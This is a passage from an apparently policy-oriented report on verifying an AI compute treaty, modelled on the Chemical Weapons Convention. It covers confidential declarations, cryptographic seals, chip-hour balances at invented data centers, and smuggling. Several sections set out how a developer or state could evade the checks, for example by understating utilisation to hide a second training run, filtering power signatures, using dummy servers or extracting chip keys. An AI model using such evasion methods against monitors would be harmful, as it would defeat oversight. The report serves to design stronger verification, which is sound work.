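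Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what members want to know. They could raise it each year if they want to watch only the leading developers. But if they want to know who can train a model with a particular dangerous ability, they have to lower it, because training such a model takes less and less computing power. With two thresholds, they can do some of both. They could lower the declaration threshold for as long as the forms remained manageable, and have inspectors spend most of their visits on the largest sites.

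## Keeping declared information confidential

Firms are more likely to report honestly if they trust that competitors won't see their figures. For this reason, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The annex lets the OPCW request only the minimum information it needs to do its job, and generally forbids it to publish information about a state without that state's consent.

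### How the Convention protects firms

The state that files a declaration chooses one of three secrecy classes for it, or leaves it unclassified. OPCW (2017) sets out the rules for each class:

| Class | Damage if it leaked | Examples | Handling by OPCW staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some | Routine confidential letters | Only staff who need it; every access logged |
| Protected | Possibly substantial | Inspection reports, unpublished details of a production process | The employee's job must specifically require it |
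| Highly Protected | Serious | Site plans, samples, lists of customers and the amounts sold to them | Written permission case by case; a senior colleague must approve copies |

The class lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date or later changes it.

A declaration's class determines how people must handle it. Every member government is entitled to see declarations of any class, because members need each other's declarations to judge whether everyone is complying. Officials in 192 other countries could therefore read the form for Northmere, the invented British chemical firm. They must protect it, and the OPCW can ask them how they do so.

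Northmere's best protection is that the form contains so little. Instead of its 40 tonnes, the form gives the code B21. These are the codes in the OPCW handbook:

| Yearly production | One Schedule 3 chemical | All unscheduled organic chemicals at a site |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 200 tonnes | B21 | No code |
| 200 to 1,000 tonnes | B22 | B31 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes | B23 | B32 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes | B24 | B33 |
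| More than 100,000 tonnes | B25 | B33 |

The ranges don't always hide a firm's output. Britain's national total is exact, so if Northmere were the only British producer of its chemical, any member could learn the firm's output from that total.

Some of the most sensitive material, such as process diagrams, photographs and customer lists, can stay locked up at the plant and never be sent to the inspectors' headquarters in The Hague. Inspectors read it at the plant during a visit.

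An accredited representative must deliver confidential declarations by hand, after making an appointment, or send them through an encrypted channel called Secure Information Exchange. The OPCW asks states not to use email, post, couriers or fax. The channel opened in 2014, and by the end of 2024 it had 126 active users from 66 states, about a third of the membership, according to the OPCW. At least 36 of the 102 states that declared their past activities that year had no registered user.

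### What happens after a leak

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If a state alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate, and can suspend a suspected employee during the investigation. The director-general can discipline anyone found responsible and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity so that a national court can hear the case. A special commission hears disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation.

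Firms benefit much less from this than states do. A firm has no right to demand an investigation itself, so it has to persuade its government to ask for one. Under the annex, the OPCW is also not liable for leaks by its staff, and firms have no guarantee of compensation.

The OPCW's security record is mixed. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers parked next to the headquarters with equipment for breaking into its Wi-Fi. In February 2020, investigators concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over the inquiry into an attack in Douma, Syria. Protesters forced their way into the building in December 2021. Bringing it up to the United Nations' minimum security standards will cost another €6 million. Hackers also send staff carefully targeted phishing emails. Member states made 25 errors in handling confidential information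 in 2023. After the OPCW gave their officials more training, they made 10 in 2024.

No evidence has emerged that the break-ins or the Douma case exposed a chemical firm's declaration. But the plans of a leading AI developer would be worth far more to a spy than Northmere's output, so an AI body would need better security from the start.

### Which AI secrets expire

The main risks for AI firms would probably be these:

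| Information | Who could exploit it | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Date and size of a planned training run | Competitors planning their own models | Until the model comes out, often less than a year |
| Chip orders and expansion plans | Competitors, landowners, stock traders | Until the chips arrive or construction starts |
| Size of an existing cluster | Competitors | Often already public for the largest sites |
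| Names of large customers | Competitors, foreign intelligence services | As long as the relationship lasts, sometimes longer |
| Security arrangements and military sites | Thieves, saboteurs, enemy armed forces | As long as the site operates |

The first two lose most of their value within months or a few years, so delaying their release is often enough protection. A treaty could make their confidentiality expire automatically, whereas the Convention's default is to protect information indefinitely. Until then, the international body's own staff would also be tempted to trade on them. Someone who knew that a large cloud provider was about to double its chip orders, for example, could make money on the stock market. The OPCW's rules already treat using information for personal gain as a possible breach.

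Customer names and security details need lasting protection, so it is usually best for the national authority or the site itself to hold them. Chemical plants keep their customer lists for the same reason.

Military sites are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to refuse to reveal where all their chips are if they consider those chips a crucial part of their power. Governments can also obstruct inspections to protect secrets that have little to do with the banned activity. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he worried that they would expose the security apparatus that protected him.

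One speculative solution is to put a small data center in a shipping container. Inspectors from both sides would check the chips and seal the container, and the owner could then move it anywhere. Sensors inside would keep reporting whether anyone had opened it. But the sensors could reveal its location if a rival set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and saw when each container registered it.

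### Four ways to reveal less

| Method | What the recipient learns | What it can still check | Available today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The rough size | The exact figure, during a visit | Yes, the OPCW uses it |
| Delay | Nothing at first, then everything | Only past activity | Yes |
| Sealed declaration | That the firm fixed a figure by a certain date | The figure, once the firm opens the seal | Yes, with ordinary software |
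| Private computation | The answer to an agreed question | Anything both sides agree to test | Partly |

#### Ranges

AI declarations would need narrower ranges than chemical declarations, and no open-ended range at the top. With tenfold ranges, like some of the OPCW's, a site growing as fast as the world's largest data center could report the same range code for almost two years. With twofold ranges, its code would change about every seven months. An open-ended top range would be worse than tenfold ranges because it would hide the differences between the largest sites, which matter most.

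#### Delays

If Tarnfield, the invented AI developer, didn't have to report its training run until three months after it started, inspectors would lose the chance to visit during the run. Harack and colleagues observe that the party being checked prefers a long delay for security, while the checker wants a short one to limit how long anyone can cheat. A compromise would be to tell a few of the international body's staff immediately and other members only after the model's release. The Convention provides no precedent for this delay, since it entitles every member to the declarations.

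#### Sealed declarations

A sealed declaration, which cryptographers call a commitment, binds a firm to a figure without revealing it. The firm files only a hash of the exact figure combined with a long random number, much like the defence ministry's hashed list of storage sites. If someone later questions the declaration, the firm reveals the figure and the random number, and an inspector checks them against the hash.

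The random number is essential, because a figure is much easier to guess than a list of sites. If outsiders knew that a run used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and the firm had rounded the figure to two significant digits, there would be only 90 possibilities. Anyone could hash all 90 in a fraction of a second and see which one matched.

A seal shows that a figure hasn't changed, but not that it was true. A dishonest firm could also file several seals with different figures for the same run and later open the most convenient one, so each run should have only one valid seal at a time. Firms might also claim to have lost the random number needed to open a seal, so a treaty should treat a seal that a firm can't open as a missing declaration.

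Someone also has to decide when to open a seal. Inspectors could open a random sample every year, and the rest once the models were on sale and the figures had lost most of their value. If they needed strong evidence of cheating first, they might never open any.

#### Private computation

Some questions require access to the model or its training data, which a developer would not want to hand over even years later. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides build, inspect and guard together. It would work roughly like this:

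1. While the developer trains its model, its systems produce hashes of the code and data, and the inspectors receive the hashes.
2. The developer later sends the files to the shared data center in encrypted form, and the inspectors send their tests.
3. Both sides review the software that will run there, but the developer can't see the tests and the inspectors can't see the files.
4. The computers confirm that the files match the earlier hashes and run the tests.
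5. Both sides receive the result, and the data center deletes the files.

The inspectors might learn only that a run stayed below a limit and used no forbidden data. They should not get unlimited questions, because seven yes-or-no answers would be enough to single out one of the 90 figures.

Automatic tests might also miss something that a person would notice. A human examiner could look more widely, but might remember what they saw, and that memory cannot be erased.

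Some of the technology already exists. Nvidia's H100 can process data in a protected mode that hides it from the machine's operator. But in October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses cheap equipment to steal keys from similar protected areas in Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which is a good reason to guard the building jointly. Baker and colleagues list small trusted clusters of this kind among the things still to be built. They also expect that states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

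A shared data center would be excessive for most declarations. If inspectors only need to check whether Tarnfield trained a model on as many chips as it planned, a sealed figure and a visit are much cheaper.

### Sealing Tarnfield's plan

Tarnfield plans to start a training run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 March 2027. In its notice of 24 February, it openly declares the site and a size range of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. It seals the exact size, the number of chips and the end date.

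In July, after the run has ended, an inspector asks Tarnfield to open the seal. The hash matches, so the inspector knows that Tarnfield settled on 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP before the run started. The inspector can compare the plan with Tarnfield's logs and with the 226 million chip-hours that Aldermoor, the data center's operator, recorded. At 38 per cent utilisation, those chip-hours also come to about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

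Suppose instead that Tarnfield had quietly extended the run to 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The range would still have been correct, so nobody reading the open declaration would have noticed anything wrong. The sealed figure would show that the run was almost three times as large as planned and that Tarnfield had failed to file a new notice. But it would not reveal a second run that Tarnfield had never declared.

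Ranges cause more trouble when a government adds them up. Suppose developers in Tarnfield's country carry out five runs in 2027, of 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3.1 and 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The true total is 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, but anyone who saw only the five ranges would know only that the total was between 5 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^27. An undeclared sixth run of 10^27 FLOP, larger than any of the others, would leave the total within those limits.

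The national authority can avoid this by collecting exact figures and declaring their sum, as Britain does for Schedule 3 chemicals. The sum protects Tarnfield only if it includes enough other developers. If there were just one other, it could subtract its own figure from the total to work out Tarnfield's. Statistical offices often withhold totals with fewer than three contributors for this reason. An AI treaty could have such totals sent to the international body but not to other members.

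Other members would still have to trust that the authority had added up the figures correctly. They could check the sum themselves with a type of seal that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991. It replaces the ordinary hash with a formula:

seal = g^figure × h^(random number)

Here g and h are fixed public values, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Multiplying two seals adds their exponents, so the result is a seal on the sum of the two figures. In units of 10^25 FLOP, the five runs are 12, 18, 24, 31 and 55. The authority would publish the five seals, the total of 140 and the sum of the random numbers. Any member could multiply the seals and confirm the total without learning the size of any single run.

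A developer could still cheat by sealing a negative number, which would lower the total. To prevent this, each developer would have to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would show, without revealing the sealed figure, that it lay within the range the developer had declared. Such proofs remain impractical for checking an entire training run, but they are quick for a single number, and cryptocurrencies such as Monero already use them to hide payment amounts.

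## Checking declarations against one another

For most trade in scheduled chemicals, the OPCW receives one record from the exporting state and one from the importing state. Its main paper check is to compare them. The OPCW records a transfer discrepancy if the two figures differ by more than the declaration threshold, or if one state reports a trade above the threshold and the other reports nothing.

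About seven in ten trades above the threshold still fail this check, despite the 2008 definitions of import and export, which the WTO describes. For 2023, members declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to one another, according to the OPCW. Of these, 807 were above the threshold, and 567 of the 807 did not match. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports 581 mismatches out of 817 for 2019 and describes the rates in earlier years as consistent with this.

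### Why most chemical trades don't match

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* explains the usual causes:

| Cause | Example | Does the state have to amend its declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting error | An official enters kilograms as tonnes, or reads "1,500" as one and a half | Yes |
| Mixture | A state counts the whole mixture instead of the scheduled chemical in it | Yes |
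| Different concentration limits | One state counts mixtures above 10 per cent and the other only those above 30, so they declare 25.8 and 21 tonnes | No |
| Thresholds for each company | Both states hear only from companies that trade at least a tonne, so they declare 1.2 and 2.6 tonnes | No |
| Year-end shipment | The goods leave in December and arrive in January, which causes a mismatch in both years | No |
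| Transit | The exporter names a country that the goods only passed through | Possibly |
| Free port | A state doesn't know about goods arriving at its own free port | Yes, once it learns of them |

Different thresholds are hard to deal with because both states may have followed their own rules correctly. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) confirms that Britain sets no minimum for reporting. American firms report only above certain amounts, so a year of small British shipments to the United States could appear in the British total but not in the American one.

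One shipment can produce several discrepancies if the exporter and importer declare it under different names. In one of the OPCW's examples, an exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under the mixture's own registry number, while the importer declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The ingredients add up to 58 tonnes, but the comparison still produces three discrepancies.

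To resolve a mismatch, the OPCW writes to the states involved, whose officials recheck their trade records. In a spreadsheet, they choose a cause from a menu and enter the quantity it explains, with a corrected total if necessary. If they find nothing wrong, they can choose "not identified", which confirms their original figure. If both states do so, the mismatch remains.

A mismatch is usually poor evidence of cheating, because innocent causes are common and a careful cheat would avoid creating a mismatch. A government that wanted a Schedule 3 chemical for weapons could import it openly and declare it correctly, because it doesn't have to declare what its factories do with the chemical afterwards. A large export that the supposed buyer's country never reports is more suspicious, but it's hard to pick out among 567 mismatches.

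The results are much better for Schedule 1 chemicals. Members declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both sides reported 28 of them. The small number of transfers helps, but so does the requirement that both states notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each one, because officials can then compare records of a particular shipment instead of two yearly totals. A treaty on computing could require the same notice for chip transfers, and serial numbers would make the records easier to match.

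### Five pairs of records for AI

An AI treaty would have more to compare than exports and imports:

| Records to compare | Who holds them | Main honest error | Likely way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold and chips in inventories | Chip makers, server makers and distributors; owners | Chips in transit or under repair | Dummy servers with copied labels |
| Exports and imports | The two governments | Chips inside servers, re-exports | Smuggling through a third country |
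| Chip-hours supplied and chip-hours used | Provider; tenant | Reserved chips that stood idle | Collusion |
| Declared capacity and electricity | Operator; electricity company | Weather, type of work | Unmetered generators |
| Declared sites and satellite images | National authorities; imaging companies and intelligence agencies | Other buildings that look similar | Small, underground or disguised sites |

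#### Sales and inventories

Nvidia mostly sells its chips to companies that build servers, and the servers may pass through a distributor before they reach a data center. Nvidia therefore often has a record of the first buyer but not of the final owner. Every company in the chain would have to report the serial numbers it received and passed on.

Without serial numbers, chips in transit would make the totals almost useless. If a manufacturer ships 6 million chips a year and each takes four weeks to reach its owner, about 460,000 are in transit on the day of the count, more than four times the 100,000 H100s at Aldermoor, the example data center. Serial numbers would let officials identify exactly which chips had not arrived and ask about them again in the next quarter.

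Manufacturers could also leave a batch out of their records. The foundry that made the chips knows how many silicon wafers it processed, but that count is only a rough check because some chips on every wafer are faulty. A wafer has room for about 60 H100s, so 10,000 wafers yield 420,000 working chips if 70 per cent work and 480,000 if 80 per cent do. The difference of 60,000 chips is more than half of Aldermoor's stock.

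Inspectors can check an inventory without seeing every chip. Suppose Aldermoor declares 100,000 chips, but 5,000 of them are somewhere else. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips, picked at random by serial number, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Baker and colleagues propose random checks of this kind from a chip's manufacture to its destruction, but they note that chips already in use would be a challenge.

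#### Exports and imports

Customs codes would help little, because a server with eight H100s falls under the same general heading as ordinary computers. The exporter would have to attach a list of the chips inside. Chips also cross more borders than most chemicals. One made in Taiwan might go into a server in Mexico and then to a data center in Texas. Mexico should report both the import and the export, because installing the chip in a server makes it more than a transit country.

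Nobody can compare two countries' records of a transfer if one of them has not joined the treaty. In their declarations for 2023, seven members of the Convention reported exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to three states outside it. An AI treaty would have a much larger gap in its records if a country with many data centers stayed out.

#### Provider and tenant

According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a provider would prepare its half of the comparison by linking its billing and allocation records to each customer and applying the usual hardware formula. If it could not measure the computation directly, it would use a default utilisation.

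The two sides should compare chip-hours, because a default utilisation rate can make their FLOP figures differ. Tarnfield, the developer that trained a model at Aldermoor, reported a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 38 per cent utilisation. If Aldermoor assumed a default of 50 per cent, it would report 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP for the same 226 million chip-hours.

Even chip-hours can differ for honest reasons. Tarnfield reserved 100,000 chips for 98 days, so its invoice might show 235 million chip-hours, but it used an average of only 96,000 chips. The difference of 9 million chip-hours is enough for a run of more than 10^25 FLOP. Both forms should therefore list reserved and active chip-hours separately.

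A dishonest provider and tenant can agree on a false figure. If one company is both provider and tenant, as when Google or Meta trains a model in its own data center, there is no second record to compare. This makes the comparison least useful for some of the largest training runs. A tenant could also split its work among several providers and still match each one's records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends that providers share information, and suggests limiting the accounting to large customers in high-risk countries because it is fairly invasive.

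#### Capacity and electricity

The electricity company keeps its own record of how much power Aldermoor draws and has no obvious reason to falsify it, but that record includes power for cooling and other overheads. If these add 10 per cent to the computers' power in winter and 20 per cent in summer, the site's demand changes by about 13 MW over the year. That is as much as 9,000 H100s would need, so an undeclared cluster of that size could fit within the seasonal variation.

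Meters on individual racks would avoid most of this error. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, as Baker and colleagues point out. Aldermoor already has diesel generators for backup.

Power use can also indicate what the chips are doing. The chips in a training run work in step, so their power use rises and falls regularly, about 0.9 times a second in an illustration in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Serving users does not produce this rhythm. But if equipment between the chips and the meter filters out fluctuations near that frequency, the training signal disappears while the rest of the pattern looks normal. A missing rhythm is therefore weak evidence that no training is taking place. Operators may have a good reason to install batteries that filter out these fluctuations, because large swings in demand can disturb the grid.

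### One year at Aldermoor

The provider's records and the tenants' declarations can be combined into a balance for the whole site. Suppose Aldermoor kept all 100,000 chips throughout 2027 and the national authority drew up this first version:

| | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 8,760 hours) | 876 |
| Tarnfield's run, from its advance notice | 216 |
| Other customers that filed declarations | 500 |
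| Idle | 60 |
| Unexplained | 100 |

At 40 per cent utilisation, the unexplained 100 million chip-hours could provide about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, so the balance must be accurate to within about 8 per cent of the site's capacity to rule out a hidden run of that size. A 10 per cent error in the other customers' figures would be 50 million chip-hours, which is most of this margin.

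Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether a facility's records and their own measurements account for all its nuclear material (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). This is harder at larger plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kg, ten times the amount the agency considers enough for a bomb.

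Larger data centers would also need more accurate balances. At Colossus 2, which has almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 69 million chip-hours are only about 0.5 per cent of a year's capacity. A hidden run at Aldermoor would need only 35 million chip-hours, or 4 per cent of a year's capacity, if it used 8-bit precision.

#### Explaining the missing hours

The national authority would first ask Aldermoor for an explanation. Tarnfield's final report shows that its run took 226 million chip-hours instead of the planned 216 million, which accounts for 10 million. Aldermoor's repair records show that chips were out of service for another 12 million. The remaining 78 million went to customers below the threshold for filing a declaration.

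The balance now adds up, but 78 million chip-hours is more than the hidden run would need. Aldermoor could have invented thousands of small customers. A good test would be for inspectors to sample the billed chip-hours at random and contact the customers behind them. If false accounts made up 69 of the 78 million, a sample of three chip-hours would almost certainly include a false one. If Aldermoor had spread the false entries evenly across all 578 million chip-hours of other customers' use, a sample of 25 would still have about a 96 per cent chance of including one. These calculations assume that inspectors can recognise a false customer.

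An electricity meter could provide another check on the original gap. An H100 at Aldermoor uses 1.4 kWh an hour when busy, including cooling. If it uses a quarter of that when idle, 100 million chip-hours take 140 GWh on busy chips and 35 GWh on idle ones. The difference of 105 GWh is about a tenth of the site's annual electricity use. But the electricity used by customers' work also varies. If that work took 1.25 kWh per chip-hour instead of 1.4, the site would use 75 GWh less, which would hide most of the difference.

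#### A second run inside the first

Tarnfield could also hide a second run by understating the utilisation of its declared one. At 50 per cent utilisation, the declared 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP would have taken only 172 million chip-hours. If Tarnfield achieved that rate but reported 38 per cent, its declarations would still appear to account for every chip-hour on the site, but it would have 54 million left, enough for another run of almost 10^26 FLOP.

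Scher and Thiergart describe a similar gap. A developer could pass off secret work as the repeated calculations that chips do to save memory.

Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce this problem. Inspectors could assume the developer used its chips efficiently and credit it only with the chip-hours an efficient run would take. They could estimate the chips' total operations from their power use and limit how many repeated calculations count. Or they could compare the detailed pattern of power and data traffic with what the declared work should produce.

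Each of these checks has a weakness. Utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the work and the hardware, so inspectors who made a strict assumption about it would accuse honest developers whose software is merely slow. Inspectors could help these developers improve their software, but that would give technical assistance to a possible rival. Power use depends on temperature, numerical precision and chip wear. A developer might also be able to imitate the expected pattern with fewer chips.

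The slow outside links that Scher and Thiergart suggest would reduce this accounting, because they keep chips out of a larger run even if the records are incomplete. If Aldermoor put 40,000 of its chips into small groups with such links, inspectors would only have to account for the 526 million chip-hours on the other 60,000, and the acceptable error would rise from 8 to 13 per cent. They would have to check the cables regularly, but that is easier than checking what 40,000 chips have computed.

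### The six-layer design

The balance can show that a site had too few spare chip-hours for a secret run, but not that Tarnfield's model is the one it declared. The design by Baker and colleagues covers both problems. For declared uses, inspectors have to establish that the developer did the work it reported and that the models, data and code follow the rules. For undeclared uses, they have to rule out secret work at known data centers and the existence of secret data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

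Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating random segments of it on chips they trust and seeing whether the results are approximately the same. But a developer might be able to fake results that pass this test, so inspectors would also need to test the data and code.

A state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false reports but only 30 per cent of secret data centers, it would build a secret data center. It might also divide the work between a declared site and a secret one, keeping each part below the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the limit for each part, perhaps to half the overall limit.

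They propose six layers, each of which could ideally verify compliance on its own:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip signs a record of its work | Some features exist, but attackers can probably get around them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Devices measure power and other physical signs | Possible to add to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
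| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | States use spies and intercepted communications | Already in use, but other states can't easily check the results |

The three technical layers are the least ready. Replacing insecure chips would be very expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate secure processor beside each existing chip, and think one version could be designed and tested in less than two years.

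The staff-based layers depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Someone in a group that large may well disclose a violation, especially if the treaty requires regular private meetings between staff and inspectors. But a government could give the work to a small, carefully watched team, which could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

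In the first years of a treaty, inspectors would rely mostly on paper records, site visits and what people tell them. The records would help them decide whom to question. If Aldermoor couldn't explain 100 million chip-hours, inspectors could interview the engineers who scheduled the work. Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification and moving to a focused investigation if the answer is unsatisfactory. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off the chips while they investigate, though this would be costly if the suspicion proved wrong.

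### Looking for undeclared sites

A secret data center has no declaration to check, so the first evidence of it has to come from elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to the six layers, because a state could build underground, underwater or inside what looks like another type of facility. But hiding a site creates other risks for the builder. For example, few companies know how to build a data center underwater, and their employees could reveal the project.

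The evidence supports this limited role. Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW rests on a small sample. Even if it holds, it would apply to Aldermoor, at 140 MW, but not to twenty linked sites of 7 MW each. Epoch AI estimates that its public list of large data centers covers less than half of the world's AI compute, although most operators aren't trying to hide. A building missing from a public list is therefore not necessarily secret.

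Satellites are more useful for checking declared sites. An analyst who has Aldermoor's coordinates can count its cooling units and notice a new building before the next report is due. Infrared images may show whether the building gives off heat. A declared 10 MW site with enough cooling for 100 MW would justify an inspection.

Public information could help with both tasks. An IAEA database automatically collects news, scientific papers, government publications and social media posts about nuclear technology, and is updated twice a day. Analysts, each responsible for certain countries, then correct the labels and discard irrelevant items. Krawec considers an AI version highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. It could include patents and shipping records for hardware. Krawec rates compulsory hardware inventories as much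 less feasible for now, since they need an international body with the power to demand them.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings. This works well for chips made after the treaty begins, provided they don't disappear between the factory and the data center.

#### Smuggled chips

American export controls provide the best evidence on how many chips go missing. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median would be less than 1 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate exist. But if all 140,000 were H100s in a single cluster, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks.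 The chips probably went to many buyers, though, and the wide range shows how uncertain the total is.

Court cases show how smugglers get around paperwork. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and had relabelled some of them with an invented brand. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia, and alleged that the three had used dummy servers to deceive auditors.

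An inspector who only read serial numbers could mistake a dummy server for a real one. A better test would be to switch on a random sample of the chips and have each one sign a random message with the secret key stored inside it. H100s have such keys. A dummy server could not produce the signature, though a skilled attacker might be able to extract a key from a real chip and use it elsewhere.

Matching sales against inventories would at least show where a new chip went missing. If a distributor reported selling 2,000 chips to a Malaysian firm that declared only 500, officials would know which 1,500 serial numbers to look for and whom to ask. Chips smuggled before the treaty would be harder to account for, because their owners might fear punishment or confiscation if they declared them. Members could promise not to penalise owners who listed such chips in the first declaration, while remaining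 free to prosecute the smugglers. Some governments would dislike rewarding buyers who broke their export rules, but without that promise the owners would have good reason to leave those chips out.

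## Late, missing and wrong declarations

Nobody can compare two declarations until both have arrived. Under the Convention, more than a fifth of the states with something to declare miss the deadline for their main yearly declaration, on the previous year's activities.

### How many states file on time

For activities in 2024, 69 states with something to declare filed by the deadline of 31 March 2025. Whether that is a good result depends on when someone does the counting:

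| Counted on | Filed on time | Filed so far | On-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 69 | 69 | 100 per cent |
| 31 May 2025 | 69 | 83 | 83 per cent |
| 31 March 2026 | 69 | 90 | 77 per cent |

The second row comes from the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), and the third is derived from the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The rate falls with every count because more states declare late, while the number that declared on time stays fixed. The rate for the 2023 declarations also fell, from 82 per cent in May 2024 to 77 per cent that December.

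For 2025, 66 states with something to declare filed on time. The total is not final yet, but if it reaches 90 again, the on-time rate will be 73 per cent.

The count is also generous, because the OPCW treats a whole declaration as on time if the state files any part of it before the deadline. This rule appears in its *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), which covers the previous year.

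Many of the 21 late declarations for 2024 did little harm. Ten arrived within 30 days of the deadline, including those from Belgium, Iraq and Latvia, which were one day late. But six states were more than three months late. Kuwait filed its 2024 declaration on 30 March 2026, a day short of a year late, but met the deadline for its 2025 declaration.

States are much better at filing their forecasts on time. Only two of the 37 states that expected to have declarable Schedule 2 or 3 sites in 2026 missed the deadline, both by less than a week. Those 37 include most of the large chemical producers, whose officials handle these forms every year. Four of the six states that were slowest to file for 2024 reported only national totals for Schedule 3, unscheduled plants, or both.

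Filing on time is a poor guide to accuracy. Uzbekistan filed its declaration for 2024 on 5 December, almost four weeks before the year it covered had ended. Syria filed its industry declaration for 2014 four weeks early, while its weapons declaration was badly incomplete.

### The record since 1997

The number of late states has moved up and down a good deal. These are the OPCW's counts at the end of the year in which each declaration was due:

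| Activities in | States that filed late |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 20 |
| 2003 | 48 |
| 2006 | 34 |
| 2007 | 47 |
| 2012 | 39 |
| 2013 | 22 |
| 2018 | 8 |
| 2019 | 28 |
| 2023 | 20 |

The Convention had far fewer members in 1997, so the first figure is less impressive than it looks. Declarations for 2019, the year of the jump, were due in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

In November 2007, the OPCW's Executive Council, whose 41 members oversee its work between annual conferences, adopted a decision on late declarations. It asked states to meet their deadlines, to warn the OPCW as early as possible if they expected difficulties, and to say whether they wanted help. It also told OPCW staff to publicise the requirements. In the next round, more declarations were late than before, 47 in all. According to the OPCW, more states filed on time from the following year, but the number of late declarations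 stayed between 34 and 44 until the declarations for 2013.

Persistent follow-up with late states probably helped more than the decision itself. In 2010, OPCW staff began meeting representatives of states that had repeatedly filed more than 30 days late. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2015), seven of the 13 states in that group at the end of 2014 filed their next declaration on time, and two filed less than 30 days late. The same report counts only one state as more than 30 days late that year, but its count ended on 31 May, and at least four more declarations arrived afterwards.

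Few states give the warning that the Council asked for. Only Denmark did so for 2024, and three states did for 2025. States that explain themselves usually cite missing legislation or trouble identifying what to declare, collecting the data, preparing the forms, or getting the declaration to The Hague. The last problem arises partly because some confidential declarations still travel by diplomatic bag. The OPCW (2026) acknowledges that this can delay both their evaluation and the planning of inspections. By the end of May 2025, 43 states had instead used its encrypted system for their 2024 declarations.

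### States that never file

By March 2026, 90 states had declared activities for 2024 and another 11 had filed nil declarations. The other 92 members had sent nothing. Most of them probably had nothing to declare, and the Convention does not require a state in that position to say so. A missing declaration therefore does not show whether a state had no activities to declare or ignored its obligations.

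The OPCW identifies missing declarations mainly by checking which states declared the year before. In 2025, it wrote to eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but not for 2024 and asked whether they still had any. If it had counted all eight as late, the on-time rate in May 2025 would have been 76 per cent, very close to the later figure. Checking against the previous year cannot find a state that has never declared its industry.

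A new member must file an initial declaration, whatever the size of its chemical industry. Tonga's was due on 28 July 2003, and at the end of May 2025 it was the only one still outstanding. Tonga is also absent from the lists of states that filed annual declarations for 2024 and, by the deadline, for 2025. The delay may have lasted this long because a small island state is unlikely to have a large chemical industry. Still, Tonga's case shows that a member can ignore its first duty under Article VI for more than two decades and remain a member.

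### What inspectors find

In 2024, 108 of the OPCW's 200 industry inspections ended with a recommendation to provide more information in declarations. The organisation does not publish how serious the gaps were. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention.

Mistakes in declarations led to three inspections of plants that should not have been open to inspection. All three were among the 137 inspections of plants making unscheduled organic chemicals. At the same rate, about 100 of the 4,441 inspectable plants in this class would be wrongly listed, though three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. It is harder to measure how often owners fail to declare a plant, because inspectors choose from a list of declared plants and will rarely come across one that was left off.

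The OPCW's handbook describes the mistakes that recur most often. Many have an obvious counterpart in computing:
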